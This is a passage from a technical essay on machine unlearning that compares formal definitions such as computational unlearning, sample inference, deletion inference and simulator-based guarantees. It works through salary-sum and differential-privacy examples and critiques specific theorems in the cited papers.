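Two distributions can meet this standard even if the KL divergence between them is large. For example, a pseudorandom generator might stretch 128 random bits to 256. Let G be the distribution of its output and U the uniform distribution over all 256-bit strings. Every string has probability 2^−256 under U, so KL(G‖U) is 256 bits minus the entropy of G. That entropy is at most 128 bits, because the generator's only randomness is its 128-bit input. The divergence is therefore at least 128 bits, or about 89 nats. KL(U‖G)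 is infinite, because U can produce all 2^256 strings and the generator can produce at most 2^128 of them.

An adversary with unlimited time can try all 2^128 inputs and check whether any of them gives the string he has been shown, and he will almost never be wrong. Trying them all would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion inputs per second. Nobody knows an efficient test that recognises the output of a good generator, although nobody has proved that such a test is impossible. Brimhall and colleagues also cite a 2022 paper by Goldwasser and others on undetectable backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone can plant in a machine-learning model without any efficient test revealing them.

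A small KL divergence is therefore not necessary for security against efficient adversaries. In principle, an unlearning method could produce a model with a very large KL divergence from a retrained one, even though no efficient adversary could tell the two apart. Brimhall and colleagues leave open the problem of constructing a general and accurate method that meets their standard.

### The computational unlearning game

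In the game behind the experiments described earlier, an adversary who has the original model must say which of two other models is unlearned and which is retrained. He sees the original before he chooses the forget set. He gets the weights of both models in the white-box version but can only query them in the black-box version, where he still has the original's weights. A method achieves *computational unlearning* if every efficient adversary is right with probability less than one half plus a negligible amount.

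Full retraining with a new seed meets this standard. Given the original model, the two models are independent draws from the same distribution, so the adversary's advantage is exactly zero. A definition of unlearning that is meant to save work should exclude this solution, and Brimhall and colleagues add a condition on the amount of work. As printed, the inequality requires unlearning to take *more* work than retraining, which is presumably a slip. They also worry about a method that returns a random untrained model, but that method would fail the game anyway, because the adversary could recognize the model by its low accuracy.

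### Nearest neighbours and deterministic methods

With a nearest-neighbour classifier, the adversary cannot tell the two models apart even by inspecting the weights, because deleting examples from the store gives exactly the model that retraining without them would give. In practice, the store's layout must match too. If the program fills each gap with the last example in the list, an adversary who can read the memory may notice that the order has changed.

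Deterministic unlearning fails the white-box game when training is random. The adversary can rerun the deletion on the original model, as described earlier, and see which of the two models matches his result. He has to guess only if the retrained model also matches. Let p be the largest probability that retraining gives to any single model. The retrained model matches with probability at most p, so he is right with probability at least 1 − p/2, an advantage of at least 1 − p. If each of four billion possible seeds leads to a different model, p is one in four billion.

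Brimhall and colleagues call training random, or "entropic", if the resulting distribution over models has a Shannon entropy of at least one bit. But their proof requires a *min-entropy* of at least one bit, which means that p is at most one half. The first condition can hold without the second. Suppose that retraining produces one particular model 99% of the time and otherwise picks evenly from 2^100 others. The Shannon entropy is about 1.08 bits, but p is 0.99. If unlearning returns the common model, the adversary's advantage is only 0.01.

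The theorem still holds despite this gap, but with a smaller advantage. An advantage of 0.01 is still not negligible. For the advantage to be negligible while the Shannon entropy stays at one bit, the rare cases would have to contain an enormous number of different models. If the rare cases have total probability q, training would need about 1/q random bits to choose among those models. Efficient training can use only polynomially many random bits, so q cannot be negligible.

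The theorem as stated covers both versions of the game, but it is harder to defend for the black-box one, where there is a counterexample. Suppose a nearest-neighbour classifier also stores a random serial number that has no effect on its answers. Deletion keeps the old serial number, while retraining draws a new one. This is deterministic unlearning of a randomly trained model, and an adversary who can read the memory will recognise the unlearned classifier. But the unlearned and retrained classifiers answer every query identically, so an adversary who can only query them has no advantage. The theorem's conclusion is still plausible for ordinary neural networks, because two different sets of weights usually give slightly different probabilities on almost any input.

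If training involves no randomness, the adversary can compute the retrained model himself, so unlearning must produce exactly that model, except with negligible probability. Brimhall and colleagues say that it must always do so, which is stricter than necessary.

### Adding noise to the answers

A developer could add fresh noise to every answer instead of changing the model, for example by training several models and publishing the result of a noisy vote among them. Brimhall and colleagues consider a service whose answers are (ε, δ)-differentially private and whose unlearning algorithm returns the original model. They state in Theorem 26 that this service passes the black-box game if and only if ε and δ are negligible.

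Tiny values of ε and δ might be enough. For example, if δ = 0 and each answer has an ε of 2^−40, or about one in a trillion, then after a million queries the total ε for one deleted record is about one in a million, and the adversary's advantage is less than one in two million. More generally, a negligible ε multiplied by a polynomial number of queries is still negligible. The paper's proof uses the KL divergence, which can be infinite when δ is positive, but adding up ε and δ avoids this.

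This argument has a gap, because differential privacy hides the training records but doesn't have to hide the random seed. Consider a network that starts with random weights and never trains. Its answers don't depend on the data, so it satisfies differential privacy with ε = δ = 0. The unlearning algorithm returns the same network, while retraining draws new random weights. An adversary who has the original network can tell the two results apart with one query. To pass the game, an unlearning algorithm needs noise that hides the seed as well as the records.

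A service that met this guarantee could be only slightly more accurate than an untrained model. The guarantee must hold for every forget set, including the whole dataset. When the whole dataset is forgotten, the service still uses the original model, but its answers have to look like those of an untrained one. For 50,000 training images and an ε of 2^−40 for each, the total ε for one answer is about 0.00000005. An untrained network that sorts images into ten classes is right about 10% of the time, so the service could be right at most about 10.0000005% of the time.

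The collapse comes from leaving the model unchanged; full retraining passes the same game without losing accuracy. Brimhall and colleagues say that their result does not necessarily apply to private training, which adds noise to the learning process instead of the answers. The same argument would apply if the developer trained privately and again returned the original model unchanged, but not if he altered the model after each request.

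The "only if" half of the theorem has a different problem, because ε and δ are only upper limits on what the answers reveal. Brimhall and colleagues argue that if ε or δ is not negligible, an adversary could eventually collect enough information to win. But a service that always answers "cat" satisfies the definition with ε = 1, as it does with every other ε, and reveals nothing. Even if ε and δ are the smallest values that a service satisfies, a proof would still have to show that an efficient adversary can find the data and queries that expose the difference, which can be hard even when the difference is large, as the pseudorandom generator shows.

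The theorem also allows any polynomial number of queries, but most differentially private services limit the number. Brimhall and colleagues consider a fixed limit impractical for unlearning, because the developer would still have to retrain completely. They suggest other ways to relax the definition, such as allowing a small fixed advantage or withholding the original model.

### Five definitions and an exact sum

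Computational unlearning hides how the developer carried out a deletion. Other definitions protect other things, and they differ even on a simple example. Suppose a company publishes the exact total of its employees' salaries and, after each deletion, the exact total for those who remain. The table shows which definitions allow this.

| Definition | What the adversary sees | What it protects | Exact sums |
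|---|---|---|---|
| Computational unlearning | The data, the original, and access to an unlearned and a retrained model | How the developer made the model | Allowed |
| Sample inference | The unlearned model and some records | Whether the records were deleted or never used | Allowed |
| Deletion inference | Both versions and two records | Which record the developer deleted | Forbidden |
| Deletion under adaptive requests | A release after the deletion | The deleted record | Forbidden if requests depend on earlier releases |
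| Safety for undeleted records | All releases and the deleted records | The remaining records | Allowed |

Computational unlearning allows exact sums because subtracting a salary from the total gives the same number as adding up the remaining salaries.

### An adversary without the original

*Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) defines a sample-inference game in which the adversary never sees the original model. The challenger randomly divides a dataset into a retained set, a forget set and a test set the same size as the forget set. She trains a model on the retained and forget sets, then unlearns the forget set. The adversary receives the resulting model and records from either the forget set or the test set, and has to say which set they came from. His advantage is averaged over all possible divisions of the data.

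The adversary has exactly zero advantage against full retraining. The retrained model depends only on the retained set, and every division has a mirror image with the forget and test sets swapped. If he tends to call blurry images "deleted", he gains as much in one division as he loses in its mirror image. Tu and colleagues therefore estimate the advantage in practice from a pair of mirrored divisions. Two random divisions would not work as well, because an adversary could memorise which records belong to which set and often reach an advantage of 1 without looking at the model.

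The zero depends on choosing the forget set at random. If people from one country ask for deletion together, their records differ from the test set in ways unrelated to unlearning, so the theorem no longer applies.

Tu and colleagues prove that an (ε, δ) certificate also limits the adversary's advantage in this game to 2τ, where τ is the limit derived earlier for telling an unlearned model from a retrained one. Replacing the unlearned model with a retrained one changes the adversary's chance of answering "forget set" by at most τ, whether the records come from the forget set or the test set. With retrained models, the average difference between the chances in these two cases is zero, so with unlearned models it is at most 2τ.

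For δ = 0, this limit is 0.10 when ε = 0.1 and 0.92 when ε = 1. When ε is above ln 3, or about 1.1, the limit exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Comparing the mirrored divisions directly gives a lower limit. The developer unlearns the forget set in one division and the test set in the other. As with the two forget sets discussed earlier, the unlearned models are within 2ε of each other, which limits the advantage to 0.76 when ε = 1. This second limit is below 1 for every ε.

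On CIFAR-10, Tu and colleagues score each method as 1 minus the adversary's advantage. Ignoring a deletion request scored 0.97 with differentially private training at ε = 50 and 0.59 without private training. They treat the drop in scores when ε rises as support for their theorem, but every finite ε they tested was at least 50, and at those values the theorem is consistent with any score.

They acknowledge that a method that deletes nothing scores as high as 0.59 partly because their attacks are too weak. The attacks test one record at a time, although the game allows an adversary to examine many together. Selective synaptic dampening scored 0.89 without private training, but in experiments by Brimhall and colleagues, an adversary with the original model could recognise its output.

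This game allows exact sums because the adversary sees only the new total, which is the same total that retraining would give. He doesn't see the old total, so he cannot compute the difference between them.

### An adversary who compares versions

Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, give the adversary two records from the training set. He can query the model before and after the developer deletes one of them, and must say which one was deleted. They assume the developer retrains perfectly, so closeness to a retrained model does not protect against this attack. In one experiment, on linear regression for Boston house prices, an adversary who picked the record whose error rose more was right 99.8% of the time.

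If the two records are salaries of 50,000 and 80,000, the fall in the total shows which one the company deleted. Exact totals therefore violate the definition, but noisy ones can satisfy it. Suppose no salary exceeds 100,000 and the company adds fresh Laplace noise, with an average size of one million, to the new total. Deleting one salary instead of the other changes the new total by at most 100,000, so ε is 0.1 and the adversary's advantage is at most 0.05. The old total does not raise this limit, because it includes both salaries in either case. For 1,000 employees who earn 50 million in total, the noise averages about 2% of that.

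Gao and colleagues also define *weak deletion compliance*. When a person deletes one of her two records, everyone except her and the company may work together to find out which one it was. They can query the company's model but never see its internal state. They may learn that she deleted something, but they must not be able to tell which record. The stricter definition by Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, described earlier, also forbids exact sums and a public bulletin board from which people can remove their messages, because others may already have seen the old total or read the messages.

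### An adversary who knows how people react

Chourasia and Shah leave out comparisons with earlier releases, but let the adversary choose the rule for how people react to those releases. Whatever the rule, a *simulator* must be able to produce nearly the same output as the company does after a deletion. The simulator is an algorithm that is given the rule and all the original data except the deleted record. If it can nearly match the company's output without that record, the output cannot reveal much about the record.

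This definition does not require the simulator to imitate retraining. Anyone could tell an untrained model from a retrained one, but a company that publishes the same untrained model after every deletion request still satisfies the definition. Chourasia and Shah count this as an advantage of their approach, because an untrained model reveals nothing about the deleted record.

Exact sums are allowed when deletion requests don't depend on earlier releases, since the simulator can add up the remaining numbers, but they can fail when requests do. In the earlier example with −2, 2 and a third number of either −1 or 1, the company's new total was 2 or −2, depending on the deleted number. The simulator receives only −2 and 2, so it cannot determine which total to produce.

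Chourasia and Shah prove that a company can avoid this problem by combining a deletion guarantee for requests fixed in advance with differential privacy for the remaining records. Earlier releases then reveal little about any one record, so people's reactions to them cannot reveal much either.

### Protecting the people who remain

The 2026 definition by Cohen and colleagues also uses a simulator, but gives it only the company's initial release and the records deleted since. The simulator has to reproduce everything the company publishes later from these inputs. If it can, an adversary who watches the deletions learns nothing more about the remaining people than he could have worked out from the initial release and the deleted records. The simplest version fixes the deletions in advance. Stronger versions let the adversary choose the order of the deletions or decide along the way which records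 to take over.

Exact sums pass because the simulator can subtract each deleted salary from the initial total. Medians fail, as in the earlier example, where the highest earner's departure revealed a colleague's salary of 35,000. The simulator cannot work out that figure from the old median and the deleted salary.

A company can satisfy this definition without deleting anything. If it publishes a result once and ignores every request, the simulator can repeat the initial release. Retraining a neural network is harder to fit into the definition because the simulator would have to produce the new model without the retained data. Cohen and colleagues therefore allow a version in which the simulator receives additional information, ideally with differential privacy. If it received the whole dataset, every algorithm would satisfy the definition.

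They also show how to protect the remaining records without adding noise after every deletion. The company adds noise to the initial total once and then subtracts each deleted salary exactly, so the error stays the same however many people leave. Hiding the deleted salaries as well would make the error grow at least logarithmically with the number of deletions. Adding noise once also works for models that depend on the data only through a small number of counts.

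A company cannot both satisfy all five definitions and publish exact sums, so if it claims to have "unlearned" a record, it has to state what the unlearning protects.

### What a usable claim has to state

Suppose a developer reports his model's KL divergence from a retrained model as 0.01 nats. To turn this into a guarantee, he has to say whether the adversary can read the weights or only query the model, and whether the adversary sees labels or probabilities. He also has to say how many queries he allows and which inputs the figure covers.

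If a service returns randomly sampled labels and allows 1,000 queries, Pinsker's inequality limits the adversary's advantage to at most 0.1 when the divergence is at most 0.00002 nats per query. The divergence limit has to hold for every input, not just on average, because customers choose their own inputs. Someone with 100 accounts can send 100,000 queries, which lowers the limit to 0.0000002 nats per query.

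Such a claim would cover a customer who has kept the original, because the calculation already assumes he knows both models in full. But a genuinely retrained model would probably not satisfy it. The two models that Dine and Furon retrained independently differed by about 0.010 nats per query, 500 times the limit for 1,000 queries. For most purposes, the comparison should therefore be with the distribution of retrained models rather than with just one.

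The claim has to describe how the developer would have trained those models, including the order of the stages, the noise, and whether he would have reused the old seed. For a model fine-tuned from a public one, Brimhall and colleagues suggest treating the fine-tuning as the learning algorithm. The unlearned and retrained models then both start from the same public weights, so resembling those weights does not help the adversary tell them apart. But the claim then covers only records in the fine-tuning data.

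If the developer publishes the weights, the number of queries no longer matters, but the developer has to give numerical values for ε and δ and say how many versions they cover. An ε of 0.1 with a tiny δ limits the adversary's advantage to 0.05 for one version. δ should be far below one over the number of deletions. If a company handles a million deletion requests at δ = 1/100,000, its certificates allow about ten complete failures.

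A guarantee against efficient adversaries also needs specific numbers. A finished network has no security parameter that can grow, so a "negligible" advantage has no definite meaning for it. A developer could instead claim that no attack using fewer than 2^80 operations has an advantage above one in a million, and state the assumption this claim depends on.

Finally, the developer has to state whether anyone outside the company can still obtain the original model. If its weights were ever public, ε and δ have to hold for each particular original, so that they limit what someone can learn by comparing it with the new model. If people could only query it, some may have saved its answers. Brimhall and colleagues accept that certified removal with a sufficiently tight bound may be enough when the adversary does not have the original. A developer who relies on this has to explain how they know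 nobody kept a copy.
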